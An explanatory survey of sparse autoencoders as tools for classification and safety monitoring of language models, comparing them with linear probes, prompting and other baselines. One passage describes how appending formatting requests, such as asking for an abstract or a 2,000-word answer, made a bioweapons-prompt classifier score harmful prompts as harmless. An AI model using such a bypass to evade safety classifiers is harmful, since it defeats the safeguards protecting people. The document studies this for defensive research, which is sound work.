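# Practical usefulness of sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks

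## What a sparse autoencoder does and what it is compared with

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a short list of active units. People can describe many of those units in a few words, such as "Arabic script" or "legal terms". Researchers have used SAEs mainly to study language models, and less often to study models of images and biological data. The technique comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that examines the parts of a trained network to try to explain how it arrives at its outputs.

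Researchers disagree about whether SAEs help with practical work. Simpler methods already exist for tasks such as spotting harmful requests or changing how a chatbot writes, and two large evaluations in 2025 found that those methods beat SAEs at detecting concepts in text and at steering a model's output. Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded by giving SAE research a lower priority. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *Position* and argue that SAEs are suited instead to finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

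### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts which token comes next. It represents each token by a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the result. Both blocks add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. This running total is the residual stream, and the numbers at any point inside the network are its activations. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones, which makes it a natural place to study the model.

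Information in a language model flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activations at the token "bar" cannot distinguish the two meanings, because the words that do so come later. Anyone who reads a model's activations therefore has to choose a token as well as a layer.

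A neuron, a single position in the MLP's internal vector, is a poor unit to study because it can respond to many unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a one-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition. A 512-dimensional space has only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly so. If each concept has its own direction, and only a few concepts are present at any one token, a network can store more concepts than it has neurons with only a little interference. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts.

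### The equations, with a toy example

An SAE is an attempt to undo this mixing. It takes an activation vector x and computes

f = σ(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

The first line is the encoder. E is a matrix, b is a list of offsets, and σ is a function that sets negative or small values to zero. The result f has one entry for each unit of the SAE, called a latent, and there are usually many more latents than numbers in x. The second line is the decoder. Each column of D is one latent's direction in activation space, and together these directions are called the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by the latent's value in f, then adds the results and a fixed offset c. The sum x̂ is the reconstruction, and x − x̂ is the reconstruction error.

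Training adjusts E, b, D and c over millions or billions of activations to make this quantity small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(f) is a sparsity penalty, which grows as more latents become active, and λ sets its weight. Training uses no labels and no specific task.

Take a made-up model whose activations have only two numbers, with four kinds of text to represent. Suppose the encoder multiplies x by each latent's direction and sets any result below 4.5 to zero. For the activation (3.1, 3.9) the sums come out like this:

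| Latent | Direction | Match with (3.1, 3.9) | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal prose | (1, 0) | 3.10 | 0 |
| Korean text | (0, 1) | 3.90 | 0 |
| HTTP requests | (0.6, 0.8) | 4.98 | 4.98 |
| Recipes | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.26 | 0 |

One latent is active, so the reconstruction is 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (2.99, 3.98), and the squared error is about 0.02. The second neuron alone would have been little help in identifying the type of text, since its activation is 5 for a strong case of Korean text and 4 for an equally strong HTTP request or recipe.

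Two latents, "legal prose" at 3.1 and "Korean text" at 3.9, would also reconstruct (3.1, 3.9), with no error. If the penalty counts active latents and λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.12 for the one-latent answer and 0.20 for the two-latent answer, so training favours the first. If λ is 0.01, the losses are about 0.03 and 0.02, and training favours the second, which describes an HTTP request as a legal document in Korean. Using this penalty means assuming that the shorter description is the true one, which is correct here because the example was built that way.

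The main variants differ in σ, in the penalty, or in what the reconstruction has to achieve:

- ReLU SAEs, the original kind, set negative values to zero and penalise the sum of the strengths (the L1 penalty), which has the side effect of shrinking the latents that ought to be active.
- TopK SAEs, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adapted for language models, keep the K largest values at each token and need no penalty.
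- JumpReLU SAEs, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each latent its own learned threshold, leave values above it unchanged, and penalise the number of active latents (L0).
- Matryoshka SAEs, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to reconstruct x by itself, which pushes general concepts into the first latents and specific ones into the rest.

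### From a one-layer model to public dictionaries

Two papers in the autumn of 2023 started the current wave of work. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on two small models and found that latents were easier to describe than neurons or the directions that standard statistical methods produce, although the advantage shrank in later layers. Weeks later, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic decomposed 512 neurons into 4,096 latents. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent and 98% of those that activated it strongly. The neuron whose activity most closely matched this latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

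In 2024 the dictionaries became very large. Anthropic trained some with up to 34 million latents on its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. It also manipulated a single direction to make a version of the chatbot that worked the Golden Gate Bridge into its responses. At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Lieberum and colleagues wrote that people hoped to use SAEs to detect and fix hallucinations, debug unexpected behaviour, and prevent deception by autonomous AI agents. They also called SAEs an immature technique, with many open problems to solve before it could be used in these ways.

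Outside researchers rely on public sets of SAEs because Claude and GPT-4 are closed models and training a good set takes a lot of computation. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in August 2024 for its open Gemma 2 models. It contains more than 400 SAEs and 30 million latents, and producing it took over a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) provides 256 SAEs for Meta's open Llama-3.1-8B model, each with about 32,000 or 128,000 latents. Newer sets include *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which covers the Gemma 3 models with JumpReLU SAEs trained with the Matryoshka method, and Alibaba Cloud's Qwen-Scope, which covers seven Qwen models. However, many published results about SAEs in general are based on the first Gemma Scope.

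### Labels, and how they go wrong

Training produces latents that are numbered but not named, and there are far too many to inspect by hand. Researchers therefore use automatic labelling, also called auto-interp. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, a language model reads texts on which a latent is active and writes a description, which serves as the label. The model then uses only this description to predict how strongly the latent will respond to other texts. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths, with 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for no correlation.

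Scores vary widely, even though the labels for the first five latents in one dictionary all sound equally plausible. A label about words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, and "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means the prediction was slightly in the wrong direction.

A label can also score high without being accurate. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the label "stop" earned a high score. The label has good recall (it covers the cases where the unit is active) but poor precision (it also covers many cases where the unit is inactive), and the scoring method rewarded mainly recall. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that responds only to some apostrophes, because other latents respond to those in "we'll" and "don't". *Automated Interpretability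 Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that average label scores can be about the same for a network with random weights as for a trained one.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat a label as a hypothesis to be tested on new texts, including near misses. Jørgensen and Hansen label latents without a language model, by matching them to the tags that users put on their posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Their method needs labelled data, so it loses some of the convenience of an unsupervised technique.

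### Splitting and absorption

Sometimes the problem is in the latent itself, and no label could fix it. In feature splitting, a broad latent such as "math" tends to break into narrower ones, such as "algebra" and "geometry", as the dictionary grows. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one Gemma Scope latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for upper-case "L". They consider this fairly harmless because both latents are easy to find and a user can combine them.

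Absorption is a more serious problem. The word "short" starts with S, so an accurate description of it would activate two latents, one for "short" and one for "starts with S". The SAE can activate only the "short" latent if it builds the "starts with S" direction into it, which keeps the reconstruction perfect and lowers the penalty. The toy example's guess about short descriptions therefore fails whenever one concept implies another. Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial concepts and four latents. The SAE recovered all four concepts exactly when they occurred independently. When the second concept was changed to occur only together with the first, the first latent stopped responding whenever the second concept was present.

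Absorption also happens in real models. One Gemma Scope latent seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81, but it does not activate on "short". A separate "short" latent carries the missing information. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from that latent, its effect on the model's spelling answers disappeared. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. A latent that seems to track biased or deceptive text may therefore miss cases that a user cannot identify from its top examples.

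### No list of true concepts

Reconstruction error on held-out data at a given sparsity, the obvious score for an SAE, does not show whether its latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents, only one of them active at a time, could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own latent, and nobody would learn anything from it. The scores are also hard to interpret. On one common measure, their GPT-4 SAE preserved 98.2% of the model's performance, yet when they replaced the real activations with its reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Researchers would like to check whether the latents match the concepts the model really uses, but no list of those concepts exists. Bricken and colleagues searched for a satisfactory measure without finding one, and relied in part on artificial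 data for which they had chosen the true concepts themselves. A practical task such as spam filtering avoids this problem because success can be measured without knowing the model's concepts.

### The simpler methods

A practical task also lets researchers compare a sparse autoencoder with a baseline, a simpler or established method given the same task and information. Studies repeatedly use four baselines.

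A linear probe is a classifier trained on raw activations. The user collects texts with and without the concept, records the model's activation x for each, and fits a weight for every entry of x, usually by logistic regression. The score is the weighted sum of the entries. An SAE probe is the same classifier fitted to the latent strengths f, and a k-sparse probe uses at most k latents, which keeps it readable. Jørgensen and Hansen think of an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels are unknown.

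Difference-in-means is simpler still, since it only subtracts the average activation of negative examples from that of positive examples. If the positive average is (2, 5) and the negative average is (1, 1), the concept's direction is (1, 4). The user can score a new text by how far its activation extends in that direction. Steering means changing a model's activations to change its output, and one way to do it is to add a multiple of the direction while the model runs. With an SAE, the user instead raises or lowers the strength of a latent.

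Prompting means asking the model in words, for example "Does this text mention dogs?" or "Work baseball into your answer." Jørgensen and Hansen remark that this baseline can seem unfair, since developers train chat models to follow instructions, but they grant that it is important in practice. The objection matters little to someone who only wants the job done. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of the desired behaviour. LoRA, a version that takes less compute, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

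All four need a known concept, one the user can name or illustrate at the start. Peng and colleagues base their distinction on this requirement. When the goal is to identify and name an unknown concept, the user has nothing to put in the prompt and no way to label the examples.

Many comparisons of classifiers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a detector gives two harmful messages scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful message scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless message, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show where to put the cut-off. In this example, a cut-off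 of 0.5 misses one harmful message and flags one harmless one, while a cut-off of 0.35 catches both harmful messages and flags the same harmless one.

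## Classifying text with labelled examples

Classifying text with labelled examples is one of the most thoroughly tested uses of SAEs. The user has examples of both classes, such as spam and ordinary email, and wants a score for each new text. Because the user already knows which concept to detect, all the simpler methods are available too. An SAE is therefore worth using only if it gives a better classifier or one that people can learn something from.

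A classifier trained on SAE latents could plausibly outperform a linear probe on raw activations when labelled examples are scarce. The probe has thousands of weights to fit. With 20 labelled emails, many settings of those weights separate the training examples perfectly, and most of them will do worse on new email. If a few latents already respond to advertising or to requests for money, a classifier restricted to those latents has far fewer weights to fit and is less likely to overfit. However, it loses the information that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for conditions in which the benefit outweighs this loss.

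### Building an SAE probe

Their recipe has five steps:

1. Choose a layer of the language model and a dictionary for that layer. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where their baselines did best, and Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents. The size of the dictionary hardly mattered, but a higher L0 made for better probes.
2. Reduce each text to one list of latent strengths. The simplest way is to take the strengths at the last token, whose activation can carry information from everything before it. The alternative is pooling, which combines the strengths from all the tokens, for example by keeping each latent's maximum.
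3. Rank the latents. For each one, compute the average strength on the positive training examples and on the negative ones, and rank by the size of the difference. Keep the top k. The study used k = 16 for probes that are easy to read and k = 128 for better performance.
4. Fit a logistic regression to those k strengths, with an L1 penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful latents to zero.
5. Choose the size of the penalty on validation data, meaning labelled examples that the fitting step did not use. With more than 128 examples, the researchers held back a fifth of them. With fewer, they rotated the held-back part, and with three or fewer they had to reuse the training examples.

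The ranking in step 3 has a weakness because latents do not share a common scale, as *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) points out. Suppose one latent averages 40 on spam and 35 on other email, while another averages 2 on spam and is never active on anything else. The ranking puts the first latent ahead, with a difference of 5 against 2, although the second may be the better spam detector. Correcting for scale helps when k is below 32 and matters little above that.

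This method has become a standard test. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses it on the same tasks to compare a model's own neurons with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input.

### The "quiver of arrows" test

Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks. Some are easy, such as spotting the phrase "living room". Others require the classifier to pick out front-page headlines, tell whether one sentence follows logically from another, or recognise a basketball player from a name alone. The baselines were five classifiers on raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on the activations' main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, a small neural network, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

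The researchers tested whether and how much SAE probes improve results for a practitioner who already has other methods, rather than just counting how often an SAE probe scored highest. For each task, they trained all the available methods, picked the one with the best validation AUROC, and recorded its test AUROC. They did this first with only the baselines and then with SAE probes added, and took the difference between the two test scores.

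That difference can be negative. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.90 on test data, and an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.88. The practitioner picks the SAE probe and loses 0.02 on the test data. If the researchers had picked winners by test score instead, adding methods could never have lowered the score, and an SAE probe that scored higher by chance would have counted as an improvement.

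With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test AUROC fell slightly. The researchers acknowledge that adding several SAE probes at once makes a misleading validation score more likely by chance, but the best SAE probe also trailed the baseline in a direct comparison. They used the layer where the baselines did best, which may have hurt SAE probes on concepts that have a cleaner latent at another layer. But they also chose k and L0 after looking at average test scores, which leaked a little test information in the SAEs' favour.

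In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) also found that probes on the residual stream beat SAE features, in their case at recognising whether a question can be answered.

### Four harder conditions

An SAE can add little when the dataset is large and balanced, so the study's main interest is its results on worse data.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | What they compared |
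|---|---|---|
| Few labels | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver with and without SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | From 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver with and without SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Logistic regression and one SAE probe |
| Covariate shift | Test texts that differ in kind from the training texts | Logistic regression and one SAE probe |

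The quiver test works only if validation data resemble test data. Flipped labels and shifted texts break that assumption, so the researchers used a direct comparison for those conditions instead.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of the four conditions. They did win on individual tasks, and the practitioner picked them on up to 40 tasks in a condition. Some of those picks are weak evidence for SAE probes, because several methods reach a perfect validation score when there are very few examples, and the researchers broke such ties in favour of the SAE. They repeated everything except the covariate-shift test on Llama-3.1-8B with a Llama Scope dictionary and reached the same conclusion, although SAE probes did better on a few tasks there under standard conditions.

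In a test of covariate shift on eight tasks, the SAE probe often generalised worse than plain logistic regression. The researchers translated three of the tasks into another language, altered the names in three others or swapped historical figures for cartoon characters, and took deliberately extreme versions of the last two from an existing benchmark. Readable, concept-level latents might have seemed most likely to help under such shifts, since a latent for a concept ought to respond to it in any wording.

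One of the failures, on the "living room" task, occurred because the best latent in the dictionary did not respond to the French phrase. The latent had an automatic label about living rooms and parlours, and by itself it reached an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on the shifted test set, which was in French. When the researchers tested it on GPT-4o translations of "living room" into 15 languages, it was most active on the English phrase and completely inactive on the French one. The label did not indicate this, so a user who chose the latent because its description sounded right would have discovered the limit only by testing it in French.

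### One to ten positive examples

In the few-labels condition, Kantamneni and colleagues reduced the number of examples in both classes together, and their most imbalanced test still had one positive example in twenty. Someone who monitors an AI system for rare misconduct may have three bad examples and thousands of good ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested this situation with linear probes, SAE probes, attention probes (which learn how much each token should count) and a simple method that compares each example with the average of each class.

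With one to ten positive examples, training probes on all the negatives, instead of discarding most of them to balance the classes, raised AUROC by 0.045 on spam detection and 0.055 on MASK, averaged over the five best probes. The gain almost disappeared with 50 to 150 positives. MASK is a benchmark in which a prompt pressures a model to contradict what it says when asked neutrally. The spam probes used Gemma-2-9B and 1,750 negatives, and the MASK probes used Llama-3.3-70B and 340 negatives.

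The benefit did not clearly carry over to a different kind of text. On text-message spam, AUROC rose by 0.012, but the share of spam the probes caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by about three percentage points.

Synthetic examples from GPT-4o-mini also helped. Adding enough synthetic spam to double the number of positives improved performance about as much as adding the same number of real examples would have. At ten or twenty times the original number, performance fell on average, probably because the probes began to learn the style of the synthetic messages. SAE probes, however, kept improving, which is a small point in their favour, on one easy task. Neither extra negatives nor synthetic positives require an SAE, so a user with very few positives can try both before training or downloading one.

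### The dispute over pooling

Anthropic had reported a more favourable result in October 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons, though they asked readers to treat the work as preliminary. With max-pooling, which keeps each latent's highest strength anywhere in the prompt, classifiers using latents did as well as those using raw activations, or slightly better, on synthetic test sets. On prompts written by people, raw activations did slightly better.

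Their SAE classifier also performed well under one large shift. On a synthetic set translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded in base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits), it had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the raw-activation classifier. This is the reverse of the "living room" result. The Anthropic classifier used many latents from the whole prompt, and its dictionary was trained on data with extra biology text, which may have contributed to the difference.

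Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the raw-activation baseline had been too weak. Bricken and colleagues had pooled raw activations the same way as latents, by taking the maximum of each entry across tokens. A latent's maximum is the strongest sign of one concept anywhere in the text, but the maximum of a raw activation's entries may have no clear meaning. For example, if activations have two entries and a concept has the direction (1, 1), a token's score is the sum of its entries. Tokens with activations (3, −3) and (−3, 3) both score 0. Taking the maximum of each entry gives (3, 3), which scores 6 even though neither token contained the concept.

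A better way to pool raw activations is to learn which tokens matter. An attention-pooled probe has two learned vectors, q and v, and computes

score = Σₜ wₜ (xₜ · v), where the weights wₜ are the softmax of xₜ · q

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, and the softmax turns the values xₜ · q into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose a text has three tokens, with values of 0, 0 and 3 for xₜ · q and −1, −1 and 4 for xₜ · v. The weights are about 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91, so the score is about 3.5. A plain average of the xₜ · v values would give about 0.7.

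Kantamneni and colleagues ran the comparison in stages on 60 randomly chosen tasks:

| SAE probes | Baselines | Tasks on which SAE probes won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled | Last token or attention-pooled | 8.7% |

Pooling therefore helps SAE probes a good deal, and much of their apparent advantage over raw activations comes from pooling only the SAE latents across the whole text. The drop from 19.6% to 8.7% is about six tasks, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The comparison in the last row is also not perfectly even, because the raw activations were combined with learned pooling and the latents only by taking the maximum. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that attention pooling might improve both kinds of classifier.

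Lead researchers Kantamneni and Engels first reported their probing work in a blog post titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" They later added a note that the findings had become "substantially more negative" after they tried stronger baselines.

By contrast, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI recommend max-pooled SAE probes over raw-activation probes when there is no computation to spare at inference. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, they trained an SAE with about 512,000 latents on GPT-4o and tested it on harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. However, their raw-activation probes used the last token or the maximum of each entry across tokens, so the objection to the Anthropic baseline also applies here.

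When there is enough compute to run the model again, Tillman and Mossing prefer a method that needs no SAE. They add a question to the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and train a linear probe on the activations that follow. This "prompted probing" needed fewer labelled examples and generalised well.

Bricken and colleagues also found that latents did worse than raw activations in a last-token test on Claude 3 Sonnet. The gap closed when the classifier received a prediction based on the reconstruction error as well. The error alone did about as well as the latents or the raw activations, so the part of the activation that the SAE failed to explain contained plenty of information about the concept. They did not investigate why, but suggested that the L1 penalty shrinks the latents and leaves a remnant of each one in the error.

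### A positive result on safety datasets

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, report a clearer advantage for SAEs. They tested detection of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training), harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. SAE classifiers on Gemma 2 models scored a macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over the classes) above 0.8, and outperformed both a probe on the last token's raw activation and a classifier based on word frequencies.

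Gallifant and colleagues' procedure differs from Kantamneni and colleagues' in nearly every step. They added up each latent's strengths over all tokens instead of using the last token or the maximum. They then binarised the totals, setting those above 1 to 1 and the rest to 0. They also skipped the ranking and gave the logistic regression the entire dictionary.

The most important difference is that the study's raw-activation baseline used only the last token. The result is therefore comparable to the middle row of the pooling table, where SAE probes looked best. The study had no attention-pooled baseline, so it cannot separate the effect of the latents from the effect of using the whole text.

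Kantamneni and colleagues also tried binarising and found that it made their SAE probes worse, but they did it after max-pooling, where the same threshold has a different effect than it does on totals. If a latent has a strength of 0.6 on each of two tokens, its total of 1.2 becomes 1, while its maximum of 0.6 becomes 0. Their test therefore doesn't refute the claim that binarised totals work well. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that both studies examined pooling, so the use of pooling cannot by itself explain the disagreement. Finding the cause would require running both methods with the same model, data, latent selection and classifier.

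### Good latents with bad labels

All the SAE probes described so far use labelled examples to find the right latents. With a public dictionary, the user might not need any examples. They could search the automatically generated labels for a concept and use the strength of the matching latent as the detector. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works.

The concepts to detect were latent labels, 500 sampled for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, which were responses that worked in the concept. The negatives were ordinary responses from the Gemma model under study. Each concept had 144 training examples, which together cost less than a cent. The test set, about 72 examples per concept, also had hard negatives that use a related word in a different sense. For a concept such as river banks, a hard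 negative might mention a bank that lends money.

| Method | What it needs | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | Labelled examples | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Labelled examples | 0.940 |
| Prompting a language model | Description of the concept | 0.929 |
| Best single latent | Labelled examples, to choose the latent | 0.917 |
| Bag of words | Labelled examples | 0.914 |
| Latent with the matching label | Description of the concept | 0.695 |

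Both SAE rows use the same dictionaries. In the bottom row, the detector is the latent whose label supplied the concept, and it scores a poor 0.695. Many labels evidently don't describe their latents well enough to predict how those latents respond to new text. For the 0.917 row, Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked the latent with the best AUROC on the training examples, which removed most of the shortfall. The dictionary usually contained a latent that could detect the concept, but it was not the one with the matching label.

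Kantamneni and colleagues found the same problem with their best latent for recognising places in Italy. It had an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search of the labels for Italy would have missed it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs performed poorly partly because of the labelling method, which tends to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas.

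Better labels would remove the largest gap in the table, but SAEs still wouldn't be the best method. A user with 144 labelled examples can get 0.942 by subtracting two averages, and a user with only a description can get 0.929 by prompting a language model. The top scores also need some caution, because bag of words, which only counts words, comes within 0.03 of the best method. Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical regularities in machine-written text. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so differences in style may have helped any method that trained on them. The order of the methods hardly changed when the researchers added 3,600 negatives per concept, which reduced the positives to about 1% of the test data.

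Limiting a classifier to a single latent is a severe restriction, and *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) tests how single units of another kind perform under it. The researchers used 600 labelled texts to choose one unit per class, either a latent from an SAE with 1,024 latents or a coordinate from a standard matrix decomposition of the raw data. They then scored the choices on 1,200 other texts. The coordinates were better detectors, so sparse training brought no advantage in this test. The comparison was not perfectly matched, because the two pools of candidates differed in size.

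### Reading the classifier

Even when the scores are equal, a classifier built on latents can be easier to inspect. Bricken and colleagues examined the latents with the largest weights in their bioweapons classifier and found one that counted strongly towards "harmless". It activated on instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics, which have no bearing on whether a request is dangerous. The classifier had learned this weight because the synthetic training data paired such instructions with harmless requests.

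They used the discovery to attack the classifier. They added each of three endings, which asked for things like an abstract or a 2,000-word answer, to 300 harmful prompts. Almost all of the resulting 900 prompts now scored as harmless, and the attack also worked on the raw-activation classifier. For comparison, they looked for weak points using the entries with the largest weights in the raw-activation classifier, and found phrases of thanks. Adding those phrases left the vast majority of harmful prompts classified as harmful.

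So inspecting the latents revealed a serious fault that both classifiers shared and that a similar inspection of raw activations missed. This was only one dataset, though, and Kantamneni and colleagues found comparable faults in other datasets by checking which tokens in a large collection of text an ordinary probe scored highest.

Latents also allow simpler classifiers. Bricken and colleagues trained decision trees, which sort each prompt through a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a latent for dangerous pathogens is active. Trees built on latents beat trees built on raw activations, though both did worse than logistic regression. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2026) presents an SAE designed specifically for text classification, and reports that its latents are easier to interpret and have more influence on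 the model's decisions.

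## Detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

People keep finding new ways to phrase requests to get around a model's safety training, so a detector of harmful requests has to work on prompts unlike its training examples. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing SAEs on this problem, which they chose because it matters in practice and because they expected SAEs to have an advantage. Linear probes did better, and the result contributed to the team's decision to deprioritize SAE research.

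### The DeepMind experiment

The task was to tell whether a user intended harm. Requests were labeled by the user's intent, not the model's reply, so a harmful request kept its label even if a jailbreak made the model comply.

The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Smith and colleagues made both classes harder to identify. They disguised harmful requests with jailbreak text, such as a role-play, and made some harmless prompts look harmful by putting alarming text inside innocent tasks, such as counting the text's words. This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and innocent tasks absent from the training data. Where the researchers had jailbreaks of different strengths, they used the weaker ones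 for training.

The test covers only some kinds of unfamiliar prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) distinguishes attacks that put a request inside a template from attacks that paraphrase or rewrite it. The jailbreaks Smith and colleagues list all add text around the request, so a thorough paraphrase might have been harder to detect.

The researchers used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and got their most reliable results at layer 20. They compared max-pooling with reading only the token that marks the end of the user's turn, and max-pooling was generally slightly better. They suspect that the model aggregates information about harm at that token, which would explain why pooling helped less here than in Anthropic's bioweapons study.

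The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the shifted data. The table also shows how much performance fell when the researchers trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstructions instead of the raw activations.

| | Training data | Unseen prompts of the same kind | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the linear probe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss with Gemma Scope reconstructions | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
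| Loss with reconstructions from a chat-tuned SAE | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With a loss of 0.048, the probe ranks about one pair in twenty incorrectly, instead of one in a thousand. The loss on familiar prompts is so small that an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

No probe on a single latent could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it and did well on unseen prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the shifted data. Two ways of choosing the latents gave similar results.

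The researchers wondered whether the SAEs themselves were the problem, since Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model had not been trained on the model's own replies. Bricken and colleagues had already found that latents made better classifiers when the classifier's data had the same format as the data used to train the model and the SAE. Fine-tuning the SAEs on real chats closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs entirely on chats worked no better than fine-tuning, and adding the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning data brought no further improvement.

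Two features of the experiment limit what it shows. The linear probe scored 0.999, so an SAE probe had almost no room to do better. Smith and colleagues had also used SAE latents, including one for question marks, to find and remove formatting differences between HarmBench and Alpaca. Without that cleaning, the linear probe would presumably have learned those differences and transferred less well. But the cleaning also helped the SAE probes, and the researchers think they could have found the differences without SAEs if they had spent more time.

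### Why sparse probes were supposed to transfer better

Smith and colleagues divide what a probe can learn into noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise is specific to the training examples, and enough data removes it. Both kinds of probe were nearly perfect on unseen prompts like those in training, so noise cannot explain the gap. A spurious correlation also holds on those prompts, but it fails when the prompts come from a different source.

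The researchers had expected harmful intent to be a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, each represented by one latent or a small group of latents. A probe limited to a few latents would then have to use the most relevant concepts, while a dense probe could also add up thousands of minor cues. They expected this limit to provide a useful inductive bias, a built-in preference among solutions that fit the training data equally well.

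A probe that uses a single latent can do better or worse on shifted data than one that combines several, and the training data may not show which latent to choose. Suppose there are two latents, "dangerous request" and "role-play". Every harmful training prompt has both at strength 1, and every harmless one has neither. Either latent alone separates the classes perfectly, and so does their sum. In the shifted data, the harmful prompts are plain requests and the harmless ones are role-plays. The sum is now 1 for every prompt, so its AUROC is 0.5, while "dangerous request" alone scores 1.0 and "role-play" alone scores 0.

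### Four explanations

Smith and colleagues suggest four things that may have gone wrong, and guess that the answer is a mixture:

1. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, even for a perfect SAE. It may also depend on the labellers' values, although it would then be surprising that linear probes transfer so well.
2. The relevant concepts may be few and simple, but the SAE has not learned them cleanly.
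3. The dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions, so that the probe has to approximate them with other latents.
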